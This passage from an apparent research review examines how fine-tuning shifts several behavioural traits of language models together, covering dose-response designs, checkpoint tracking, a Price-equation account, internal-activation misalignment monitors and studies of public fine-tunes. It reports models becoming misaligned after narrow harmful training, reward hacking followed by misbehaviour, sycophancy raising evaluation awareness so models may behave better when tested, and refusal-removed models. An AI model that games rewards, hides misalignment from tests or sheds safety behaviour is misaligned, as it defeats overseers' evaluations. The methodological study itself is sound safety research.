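The variants with reversed answers scored below the starting models on all three traits, so drift can't be the main explanation. But the training was barely specific to its target, since psychopathy rose the most in every row, even after training for narcissism. Machiavellianism was already the starting models' highest score, and it was also the highest in every dark variant, a result Lulla and colleagues emphasise.

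In Lulla and colleagues' study, off-target shifts were about as large as on-target ones, a ratio far above the 0.27 that Hunter and colleagues found. But all three traits are closely related, while the 24-trait battery includes many that have little to do with each other. Lulla and colleagues also used questionnaires for both training and testing, so the models may partly have learnt a way of answering questionnaires.

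### Changing the dose

A single fine-tune shows what happens at one strength of training. In a dose-response design, researchers train a series of variants with increasing amounts of trait-bearing data and measure how each trait changes. They can vary the share of such data in a training set of fixed size, the number of examples, or the number of training steps. Only varying the share keeps the total amount of training the same, so drift should stay roughly constant, and the variant with a 0% share is a matched control. Adding examples or steps usually increases drift.

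Researchers also need several seeds at each dose, to check that a jump between two doses is larger than the difference between two runs at the same dose. In Kaplan's repeat runs on Qwen3.5-9B, a second seed changed the shift in self-interest by at most about one percentage point.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different shares of incorrect answers. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code the share had to reach 75%. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, testing five mixtures in four subjects with three seeds for each. The table below gives the share of poor or dangerous answers on the subject itself, and the share of answers to unrelated moral questions that a judge rated as evil.

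| Share incorrect | Code: bad answers | Code: evil answers | Finance, obvious errors: bad answers | Finance, obvious errors: evil answers | Finance, subtle errors: evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 0% | 57% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 49% | 0% | 84% | 22.5% | 38.9% |

In finance, it took less incorrect training data to produce bad advice than to produce evil answers. In code, with the most incorrect data, half the coding answers were bad, but none of the answers to unrelated questions were evil. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that even 10% of incorrect data sharply reduces safety, but these figures don't support that. Their moral results for health can't support it either, because the table that should report them repeats the finance figures.

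An apparent threshold may also come from a test that misses changes when little of the data is harmful. With reasoning on, Kaplan's variants showed no detectable shift in self-interest until 90% of the data was harmful, when their share of aligned answers was about 9 points lower. With reasoning off, the share had already fallen by about 5 points at 25% harmful data, and the drop grew steadily to 43 points at 100%. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although their test still detected no misalignment.

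Thresholds also affect correlations. Suppose five variants have harmful shares from 0% to 100%, and trait A rises in step with the dose. The other three traits in this invented example all depend on the dose too, but in different ways:

| | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait A | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | |
| Steady rise | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 1.00 |
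| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.71 |
| Reversal | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0.00 |

If the study had stopped at 75%, the trait with a threshold would never have moved, and its correlation with A would be undefined. Using ranks doesn't help, since the Spearman correlations for the last two rows are also 0.71 and 0. A reversal can happen when heavy training makes a model incoherent, because a judge may then count fewer of its answers as misaligned. Wang and colleagues found more incoherent answers late in reinforcement learning and chose earlier checkpoints for that reason. Plotting each trait against the dose would show both the threshold and the reversal.

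A high correlation across doses can also mislead. In Kaplan's results with reasoning off, the declines in self-interest and in acceptance of human oversight correlate at 0.95 across six doses. But, as with checkpoints, two traits that both worsen along the series will correlate even if different parts of the data affected them. To find out whether the traits usually move together, researchers need many different datasets, not just many doses of one.

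### Broad spillover and narrow spillover

Developers often train for a whole character at once. In character training, they write the values they want in a document called a constitution and train the model to follow it. *Side Effects of Character Training* applies the spillover matrix to this method by scoring each trained model on its own constitution and on all the others. Most models acquired the intended values, but their scores on other constitutions also changed. Prompting a model with a constitution could have different effects from training on it.

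The scores come from a method that *EigenBench* (2025) introduced and tested on six small models, including a Llama 3.1 8B trained on a constitution about being loving. The method produces Elo ratings, like those used in chess, which reflect only differences between the models being compared. If all the models drifted by the same amount, their ratings would not change.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model for fifteen good traits together, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with conversations that rewarded these traits, and compared the model with one that had received the same amount of standard training. The model trained for the traits did better on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations, by 9.1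 percentage points on average. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

A control model trained on the same conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness, did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations. The model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven of them. The gains therefore came from the reward and not from the topics of the conversations.

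Some of the change was extra caution, as the refusal rate on the alignment evaluations rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. But among questions that neither model refused, the new model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better on science and programming tests, so greater general capability could account for part of the improvement. Because the fifteen traits were trained together, the experiment can't show which trait caused which improvement.

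The same study shows that spillover depends on a model's earlier training. Jagadeesh and colleagues used bad medical advice to fine-tune both the beneficial-trait model and an earlier version, saved before this reinforcement learning began. Their scores on a health benchmark fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35 respectively. On general alignment questions, the beneficial-trait model's score fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the earlier version. A link between bad medical advice and general misalignment in one model may therefore be much weaker in a later version of it. The comparison doesn't show whether the beneficial traits caused the difference, since any long reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

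Sycophancy training had a narrower effect. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sycophantic answers, then tested how well the models could tell text in the style of AI researchers from text in the style of ordinary users. Baek and colleagues treat this ability as a sign of evaluation awareness, meaning that a model can recognise a test. The ability rose significantly in three models (p = 0.012 to 0.037) and less clearly in the fourth (p = 0.089). Misalignment rose by less than 5 percentage points.

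The significance tests compare each model with its starting point, not with a matched control, so drift could explain part of the rise in awareness. The small measured rise in misalignment may also understate the real spillover, because a model that has become better at recognising tests may behave better during them.

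## Do traits move together during a training run?

Two traits can shift by the same amount over a fine-tuning run but at different times, for example one in the first twenty steps and the other near the end. Comparing the model only before and after training can't show this difference. Scoring a series of checkpoints from the run shows which trait changed first, how fast each one changed, and whether there was a turning point at which several changed at once.

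In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure how quickly a trait changes during training. They asked models 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Their "drift time" is the share of a training stage that a model needs to come within the 95% confidence interval of the most extreme value it reaches. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-3B on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of only 9%. A noisier test has a wider confidence interval, which the model enters sooner, so the drift times of two traits are comparable only if both tests are about equally precise. Step counts are also hard to compare across training methods. Wang and colleagues, for example, saw misalignment after far fewer steps of supervised fine-tuning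 than of reinforcement learning.

Turning points are harder to establish, because a sudden jump may come from the test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for a second statistic, connected to the mechanism, that changes at the same moment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *An Emergent Mirage* while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Earlier work had reported that a model's adapter weights change direction sharply when misalignment begins. Rao and colleagues found such a turn at about step 200, but it did not match the changes in the misalignment rate. Later in training, the weights turned repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned.

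### The Price equation

A trait can change during reinforcement learning even if nobody rewards it. Soubki and colleagues explain this with George Price's 1970 equation for natural selection. In their version, the population is the set of a model's possible responses, and training makes some of them more common.

At step t, the trait level is T_t = E_t[s_t], where s_t is a response's trait score and E_t averages over prompts and responses, weighted by their probabilities Pr_t. One update multiplies the probability of each response by a weight, ω = Pr_{t+1} / Pr_t. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so the average weight, E_t[ω], is also 1. The derivation takes four steps:

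1. The new trait level is the average of the new scores under the new probabilities, which equals E_t[ω · s_{t+1}].
2. Each new score is the old score plus a change, s_t + Δs, so the new level is E_t[ω · s_t] + E_t[ω · Δs].
3. Subtracting the old level gives ΔT = E_t[ω · s_t] − E_t[s_t] + E_t[ω · Δs].
4. Because E_t[ω] = 1, the first two terms equal E_t[ω · s_t] − E_t[ω] · E_t[s_t], which is the covariance of ω and s_t.

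The result is the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov_t(ω, s_t) + E_t[ω · Δs]

The covariance is called the selection term, and the rest is called the transmission term. In the invented example below, a model has four equally likely responses, and an update makes the first two more likely.

| Response | Old probability | Weight | New probability | Trait A | Trait B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
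| 2 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

For trait A, the average of weight times score is (1.4 + 1.2) / 4 = 0.65. Subtracting the average weight times the average score, 1 × 0.50, leaves a covariance of 0.15, so the level of A rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The same calculation for trait B gives a covariance of 0.05 and a rise to 0.55. A and B are uncorrelated across the four responses, but they rise together because both have a positive covariance with the weights.

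The transmission term matters only if the same response can get a different score after the update. The term is zero for traits that researchers score from the text alone, such as flattery, because the score does not depend on which checkpoint wrote the text. But if they measure a trait from the model's internal activity, the same text may get a different score. For example, if response 1's score on trait A falls from 1 to 0.8, the transmission term is 1.4 × (−0.2) / 4 = −0.07, and the level rises only to 0.58.

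Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for when selection changes a trait that isn't rewarded. They compare it to the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes, which were bred only for tameness but also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

### Testing the equation

The first experiment used a table of probabilities in place of a language model, with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the response. The trait's level rose when the trait was more common among good responses and fell when it was more common among bad ones. The equation has to hold exactly here, so this experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it. A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so researchers have to estimate the covariance from a sample.

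To see how well this works for sycophancy, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. In five groups of runs, a user suggested an answer to each problem, and the suggestion was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. A sixth group had no suggestions. Only correct answers earned a reward. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the model picked a wrong option when the user suggested it than when the user suggested a different wrong option.

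Sycophancy ended near zero in the runs with no suggestions or with mostly wrong ones. When half the suggestions were correct, one of the three runs ended with the model following almost every wrong suggestion. When 75% or 90% were correct, two of the three did. In each of the six groups, averaged over three runs, the change estimated from the covariances was within 0.016 of the measured change.

Soubki and colleagues next tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate components. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero. The estimated and measured changes from step to step correlated at 0.98, with a slope of 1.02.

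When they trained every layer, transmission became important for some features. In the first three updates, selection raised one feature by about 0.10, but transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so its level fell by about 0.05. A fall in an internal measure of a trait doesn't necessarily mean, then, that the model gives fewer responses with that trait.

Calculating the weights requires the updated model, so, as Soubki and colleagues note, the equation can explain a change after it happens but can't forecast it. Their language models were also small, and sycophancy towards arithmetic hints is a mild trait.

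### Hallucination and malicious behaviour

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data, each in clean, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions. GPT-4.1-mini rated hallucination and malicious behaviour from 0 to 100 every two training steps, at 210 to 281 checkpoints.

In the medical runs with misaligned data, hallucination began to rise at step 2 and malicious behaviour at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, the malicious score had reached 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. With misaligned mathematical data, hallucination rose above 60, but the malicious score stayed below 1.

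Park and colleagues propose hallucination as an early warning and put its lead in the medical runs at 18 to 22 checkpoints. But their own onset times are only 12 to 14 steps apart, or six to seven checkpoints. They also trained only one model on each version of the data, so the lead might differ with another seed. The warning can also be a false alarm, as it was in the mathematical runs.

### Tracking traits inside the model

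Running a large battery of tests at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activity instead, which takes less compute. They chose honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence as their seven traits. For each trait, they gave the starting model some system prompts that called for the trait and some that called for its opposite. The trait's direction is the average difference in internal activity between the two sets.

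Nghiem and colleagues then fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the model's activations had moved along each of the seven directions. A single combination of these movements, mainly lower harmlessness and helpfulness with higher power-seeking, explained 78.6% of the variation between runs. This is partly because the directions overlap, but one combination still dominated after they corrected for the overlap. In Llama and Gemma, harmless mathematics training moved the model in almost the same direction as harmful medical advice, though less far, so much of the common movement is drift that also occurs with harmless training.

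For each language model, Nghiem and colleagues fitted a statistical model on four training datasets to predict the misalignment rate from the seven movements, then tested it on three other datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, which was true of 217 of the 468 test checkpoints. The table compares their monitor with monitors that use other signals.

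| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main combination only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| One "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, so the choice of traits matters. Nghiem and colleagues also trained matched pairs of variants, one on dangerous and one on harmless advice about extreme sports. The harmless advice moved some models up to 72% as far as the dangerous advice did, but the monitor gave false alarms at only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints.

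The monitor gave little advance warning. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it detected the danger before the behavioural test in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its performance also depends heavily on the model used to fit it. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint without refitting and 16.4% of them after refitting.

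### Broad changes first, specific ones later

Traits may be more closely linked early in training than later. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found this pattern for colour preferences in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Zhao and Zhong told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved a particular colour, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy, the "student", on the numbers. They did this for 30 colours and measured how each student's probability of naming each colour as a favourite changed, which gave a 30-by-30 spillover matrix for every checkpoint.

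At step 43, the students had all changed in much the same way. Blue, the original model's usual favourite, had become less likely in 29 of the 30 students. The matrix had an effective rank of 1.09, so a single pattern described almost all of it. By step 471, the effective rank had risen to 4.74 and the students had become more distinct.

The more specific changes didn't always favour the teacher's colour. In the student of the vermilion-loving teacher, red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion had all become more likely by similar amounts at step 50. By the end of training, the student was roughly 54,000 times as likely as a control student to answer "red", but only about 1.2 times as likely to answer "vermilion".

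Someone who stopped measuring at step 43 would have concluded that nearly all the preferences move together. Zhao and Zhong adjust for such shared changes by double-centring the matrix, which means subtracting each row's and each column's average and adding back the overall average. Unlike most traits, colours compete to be the favourite, so a gain for red has to come from other answers, whereas a model can become more sycophantic and more power-seeking at the same time.

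### Why trends correlate

Two traits that trend during the same run will correlate even if they are unrelated, as in this invented example:

| Checkpoint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait A | 0 | 12 | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| Change in A | | +12 | +8 | +12 | +8 |
| Trait B | 0 | 6 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Change in B | | +6 | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The scores correlate at 0.99, but the changes between checkpoints have a correlation of exactly zero. A larger than usual rise in A does not help predict whether B also rose more than usual.

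Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the responses in its training data. In most cases, misalignment rose as the logarithm of the loss fell. Two traits that both depend on how much of the data the model has learnt will rise together even if neither affects the other.

Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same model, so their scores are not independent observations. This dependence between nearby values in a series is called autocorrelation. Suppose researchers have removed the trend from both traits, and each remaining value is related to the one before it with a correlation of a for the first trait and b for the second. If this dependence fades steadily with distance, n checkpoints are worth about

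n · (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

independent observations. With 240 checkpoints and a = b = 0.95, that is about 12. A correlation of 0.13 would be significant at the 5% level with 240 independent observations, but with 12 it would have to reach 0.58.

Nghiem and colleagues avoid this mistake when they calculate the uncertainty of their error rates. They resample the 36 test runs rather than the 468 checkpoints, so all checkpoints from a run stay together. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 3.6% for the share of dangerous checkpoints missed.

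### Separating a real link from a trend

The simplest remedy is to correlate first differences, which are the changes from one checkpoint to the next, as in the table above. A steady trend adds the same amount to every difference, so it no longer affects the correlation. But many traits change quickly at first and then level off, so their differences will still correlate. In Soubki and colleagues' experiment on every layer, leaving out the first interval lowered the correlation between estimated and measured changes from 0.999 to 0.897.

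Differences are also noisier than scores. If each score has independent measurement noise with variance v, the difference between two scores has noise with variance 2v. The real change between neighbouring checkpoints, meanwhile, may be tiny. Comparing checkpoints that are further apart helps, but leaves fewer differences to analyse.

Subtracting a matched control's score at each checkpoint can remove nonlinear trends. Wang and colleagues did this because some measures, including hallucination, rise during fine-tuning whether or not the data is harmful. Park and colleagues propose an early rise in hallucination as a warning, but without a control, it could not be distinguished from a rise that also occurs in harmless runs.

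The control data has to match in form as well as topic. Rao and colleagues trained their misaligned model on safe answers to the same financial questions, but these answers were much longer than the risky ones. Misalignment seemed to disappear after only 40 examples, and training on risky advice again did not bring it back. When they matched the lengths, risky training made the model misaligned again, so the apparent lasting recovery was largely an effect of answer length.

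Even with a good control, a single run is only one observation. In the sycophancy experiment where half the suggestions were correct, a researcher who trained only one model could have found near-total sycophancy or much less, depending on the seed. With many seeds, researchers can check whether the runs in which trait A rises most are also those in which trait B rises most.

### Why the first trait to move may not be the cause

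Lead-lag analysis tests whether changes in one trait tend to come before changes in another. Researchers correlate the change in trait A at each checkpoint with the change in trait B some number of checkpoints later, and repeat this for different delays. If the correlation is highest at a delay of three checkpoints, A leads B by three checkpoints. The method needs closely spaced checkpoints, and trying many delays makes it more likely that one will show a strong correlation by chance.

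Even if A really does change before B, that doesn't show that A causes B, because a single change in the model can appear in two tests at different times. Suppose training raises the log-odds of both traits by 1 at every step, but A starts at −3 and B at −8. The rates are 4.7% for A and 0.03% for B at the start, 50% and 0.7% after three steps, and 99% and 50% after eight. A reaches 50% five steps before B, although training raises the log-odds of both equally and neither trait influences the other.

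*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports such a delay in a 360-million-parameter model. For one test sentence, the gap between two logits (the numbers the model converts into probabilities) grew by only about 0.01 per step. The measured score hardly moved for nine steps and then jumped from −0.1 to 0.95 in one step. For another sentence, the score rose continuously from the first step.

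The same could be true of hallucination and malicious behaviour in Park and colleagues' medical runs. Park and colleagues suggest that malicious behaviour appears later because safety training suppressed it more strongly, so it would have to rise further before a test could detect it. The harmful data could then be raising both traits from the start.

Stronger evidence comes from changing one trait and seeing what happens to the other. UK AISI's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces an Anthropic experiment in which models learnt to reward hack, earning reward without properly doing their coding tasks, and then misbehaved on unrelated tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* says that preventing the hacking was one of three measures that worked against this misbehaviour. That suggests the hacking caused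 it, which the order of events alone wouldn't show. However, the same post describes other models that hacked their rewards without becoming egregiously misaligned. Those models were trained only with reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had also trained its models on synthetic documents.

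## What can public fine-tunes on model hubs show?

When researchers train every variant themselves, they usually start from the same few models, use one training method, and take their data from one or two language models. A correlation between traits may then hold only for models made that way. Public fine-tunes are much more varied. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, hosts more than two million models, many of them fine-tunes that companies, universities and hobbyists made for their own purposes, such as writing code or chatting in German. Correlations across these models would describe fine-tuning as people practise it. They would also cost less to study, because the models are already trained.

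### Turning a hub into a sample

Uploaders can tag a model with the name of the model they started from. Researchers use these tags to list the derivatives of a few base models, then filter the list by size and type. They read the model cards (the pages where uploaders describe their models) for details of the training. They also remove duplicates, many of which are quantised copies, which have less precise weights to save memory. Finally, they run the same battery on the remaining variants and the base models.

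These steps may leave few models. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, began with 2,688 tagged derivatives of four base models with one to two billion parameters. Keyword searches of the model cards cut these to 1,298. A language model then checked which cards documented the task, the training method, the dataset and any safety measures. Only 362 documented a dataset, and 147 covered safety. Han and Takahashi picked a varied set by hand from the better-documented models and kept two of the four families. The 14 models they evaluated were two chat assistants and twelve models for comparison.

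Their battery of 15 benchmarks gives each model four scores, for refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests, and general capability. Across the eight models they compared with the Llama assistant, losses on the two refusal scores correlate at 0.89. But one of the eight is the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, which is not a fine-tune of the assistant and never had its safety training. Another has a similar profile. Without these two, the correlation is 0.36. Six models are too few to estimate the true correlation, but the drop shows that the result depends heavily on which models count as variants.

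Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested the largest sample, just over 2,000 public models from four families, in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*. They selected up to 400 full fine-tunes and 400 adapters from each family, taking the 300 most popular of each type and 100 at random. Many of the selected models failed to download or run. The tests covered only abilities such as mathematics and coding, not sycophancy or deception.

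Kahana and colleagues also ran each model with and without its own system prompt and kept the better score on each task. A trait study can't do this, because neither a higher nor a lower trait score is better. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt, which makes the scores comparable. But the prompt included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, so it may have hidden some loss of safety.

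Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, collected metadata on 834,963 models and narrowed them to 49,982 adapters with readable configuration files. They used these only to identify common base models, training methods and datasets. They then trained 235 variants of their own on ordinary conversations and another 96 on coding tasks, which gave them control over the training but lost much of the variety of public models. The variants that became safer did not reliably become fairer.

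*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024), an early study of community fine-tunes, measured only toxicity. It tested 28 models, including two popular community variants of each of six assistants. An "uncensored" variant of Llama-2-7B gave toxic responses to 10% of prompts, compared with 6.3% for the original assistant. For a Gemma-2-2B variant with a similar purpose, the rate was only 0.8%, compared with 0.6% for the original, so a variant's label is a poor guide to how far its traits have shifted.

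No published study appears to have measured many traits across many public variants. Kahana and colleagues tested many variants but did not measure behavioural traits, and Han and Takahashi measured several kinds of behaviour in only a few variants.

### Which models end up in the sample

People choose what to upload, and researchers often choose from the most downloaded models. According to Kahana and colleagues, 0.0015% of the models on Hugging Face account for 95% of downloads. Selecting by popularity can make unrelated traits correlate. Suppose half of all variants are unusually capable, half are unusually compliant, and the two traits are unrelated. If the popular variants are those with at least one of these traits, a third of them have both, a third are only capable, and a third are only compliant. Among popular variants, the two traits correlate at −0.5.

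Selecting models by their documentation introduces its own bias, because makers who write careful model cards may also train more carefully. Han and Takahashi acknowledge this bias in their sample. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found that 67% of the 1.86 million Hugging Face models they studied had a card. About 30% of derivative models had cards with wording typical of automatically generated text. Training data is documented even less often. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which only 14% had a disclosed training dataset. Without knowing what a maker was training for, researchers can't tell spillover from a shift that the maker intended.

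Some developers deliberately remove a model's refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models of this kind from January 2024 to March 2026, each repackaged 2.4 times on average. A sample that includes the repackaged copies counts the same change several times. Even without the copies, removing refusals can dominate the correlations between traits, because it raises every trait that a model should avoid showing by refusing.

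Suppose a quarter of the variants have had their refusals removed, which raises two traits by 40 points each. Apart from that, the two traits vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Across the whole sample they correlate at 0.75, but within either group the correlation is zero. Researchers should therefore report the correlations with and without these variants.

Merged models, which combine the weights of two or more fine-tunes, are also difficult to study because there is no single starting model whose score a researcher could subtract. Laufer and colleagues leave merges out when they compare related models.

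Developers also change several things at once. A German chatbot may differ from its base model in language, response length, training method and safety data, and nobody has trained a matched control for it. A public sample could therefore show which traits occur together in the models people download, which may be enough for a company that wants to screen them. But researchers need controlled training experiments to find out which change affected which trait.

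### Why 200 variants may be worth only eight

Variants of one base model share their pretraining, and often their safety training, so they are likely to resemble each other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports an audit of 21 open-weight models in which the tendencies to refuse and to comply were stable within model families, even across generations and sizes. Researchers who treat related models as independent observations will overestimate how much they know. Linguists have the same problem, which they call Galton's problem, because languages can share a feature inherited from a common ancestor.

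The intraclass correlation, c, measures the strength of this resemblance. It is the share of a score's variance that comes from differences between families. Suppose a study has k families with m variants each, and the score's total variance is V. Then cV lies between families and (1 − c)V within them, so the variance of the overall average is

cV / k + (1 − c)V / (km) = (V / km) · [1 + (m − 1)c]

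If all km variants were independent, the variance would be only V / km. The factor in square brackets is called the design effect, and dividing the number of variants by it gives the effective sample size. For 200 variants split evenly across four base models, with c = 0.5, the effective sample size is 200 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 8.

| Base models | Variants of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
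| 4 | 50 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 19 |
| 40 | 5 | 67 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |

Adding more variants of the same four models would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed k / c, which is 8 here. The same formula applies to test prompts, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses it for prompts written from a common template.

The figure of 8 applies to estimating an average. For the correlation between two unrelated traits, the product of their intraclass correlations replaces c. If both intraclass correlations are 0.5, the 200 variants provide as much information as about 15 independent models. A correlation would then have to reach roughly 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.14 for 200 independent models.

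### Subtracting the base model and fitting family effects

The simplest remedy is to subtract the base model's score from each variant's score, but this doesn't remove differences in how families respond to fine-tuning. In Han and Takahashi's results, the score for answering harmless requests fell in all four Qwen variants, by 20.1 points on average, but rose by 2.6 points on average in the Llama family. Taraghi and colleagues gave four assistants comparable training and found that safety declined most in Gemma, while Llama stayed comparatively stable. Subtraction also passes any error in the base model's score on to all its variants, so that score is worth measuring especially precisely.

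Researchers can also fit family effects, using a statistical model that gives each family its own average. With enough data, the model can also give each family its own slope, so a trait can respond more strongly in some families than in others. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) does both when analyzing how accuracy rises with model size, and explains that confidence intervals would otherwise be too narrow.

Researchers can use a related method to estimate two separate correlations, one between family averages and one among members of the same family. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, used it to test a claim that languages with more speakers have a larger number of distinct speech sounds. Across 1,182 languages, the correlation was 0.39 when pooled, 0.58 between families and −0.07 within families. Jäger concludes that speaker numbers probably don't affect the number of sounds directly, and that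 a third factor connected with geography and history explains the pattern between families.

In a study of fine-tunes, the correlation within families is the one that helps predict side effects. The correlation between families also reflects how developers made the base models, and with four base models it is calculated from only four points.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable with so few families. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. A study of four families can draw conclusions about those four, but it has little basis for generalising to others.

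### Using family trees

Family effects treat all variants of a base model as equally related, but many public models are fine-tunes of other fine-tunes. Suppose one maker removes the refusals from an assistant, and ten others fine-tune the result for different tasks. All eleven models comply more with harmful requests and give fewer warnings than the original assistant, although these traits changed together only once.

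Biologists deal with this by using the whole family tree. In Jäger's version for languages, the expected similarity between two relatives shrinks exponentially with the length of the path between them on the tree. The method then tests whether two features tend to change together along the branches. Jäger applied it to 422 languages to test whether those with more prefixes are also more likely to use prepositions. With family effects alone, the correlation within families was 0.50, with a 95% interval from −0.67 to 0.98. With the tree, the estimate was 0.35 and the interval was 0.07 to 0.62, so the link is probably real.

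Another option is to sample only a few members of each family. Macklin-Cordes (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, objects that this discards most of the data and still doesn't make the observations independent.

AI researchers have an advantage over linguists here because a model's ancestors are often still available. Researchers can score each variant's immediate parent and correlate the changes from parent to child. In the example above, the removal of refusals would then count once, and the ten later fine-tunes would contribute only their own changes.

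The difficulty is finding out which models descend from which. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their ancestry, and proposes recovering it from the weights. *PhyloLM* (2024) infers relationships from the text that models generate, so it also works without access to the weights, but a model trained on another model's answers can come to resemble it without descending from it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model has exactly one parent, which is false for merged models, and that no intermediate model is missing, which is false when some have been deleted or are private.

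Fine-tunes may also differ from species in how they change. Laufer and colleagues compared metadata such as licences, languages and tasks, and found that two fine-tunes of the same parent were more alike than either was to the parent. This suggests that makers tend to change models in the same direction. If traits change the same way, which Laufer and colleagues did not test, the common change would be drift.

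### Holding out whole families

Researchers who want to predict one trait from another should test the prediction on families they did not use to fit it. With a random split, nearly every test variant has close relatives in the fitting data, so a rule that only distinguishes families can still predict well. With four base models, researchers can fit the rule on variants of three, test it on variants of the fourth, and repeat this until each family has been the test case.

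The difference can be large. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, for example, failed on a larger Qwen model. Variants of a popular dataset should also stay together on one side of the split, because if makers have used that dataset on all four base models, a rule may reflect only its effects.

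## How precise must the scores be, and how many variants are enough?

When a prediction fails on a held-out family, the two traits may be unrelated in that family, or the scores may be too noisy to show the relation. Noise makes correlations look weaker than they are, and an estimate from few variants can be far from the true value. Training more variants, repeating each training run and writing more prompts each reduce a different kind of error.

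### Where the noise comes from

A recipe here means a starting model together with the training data and settings. Training one recipe with two seeds gives two variants. If researchers repeated a study, a recipe's score on a trait could change for five reasons:

| Source of noise | Why the score changes | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses | The same variant answers a prompt differently each time | More responses to each prompt |
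| Choice of prompts | Other prompts for the same trait would suit some variants better | More prompts |
| Prompt wording | Small edits to a prompt change the answer | Several wordings of each prompt |
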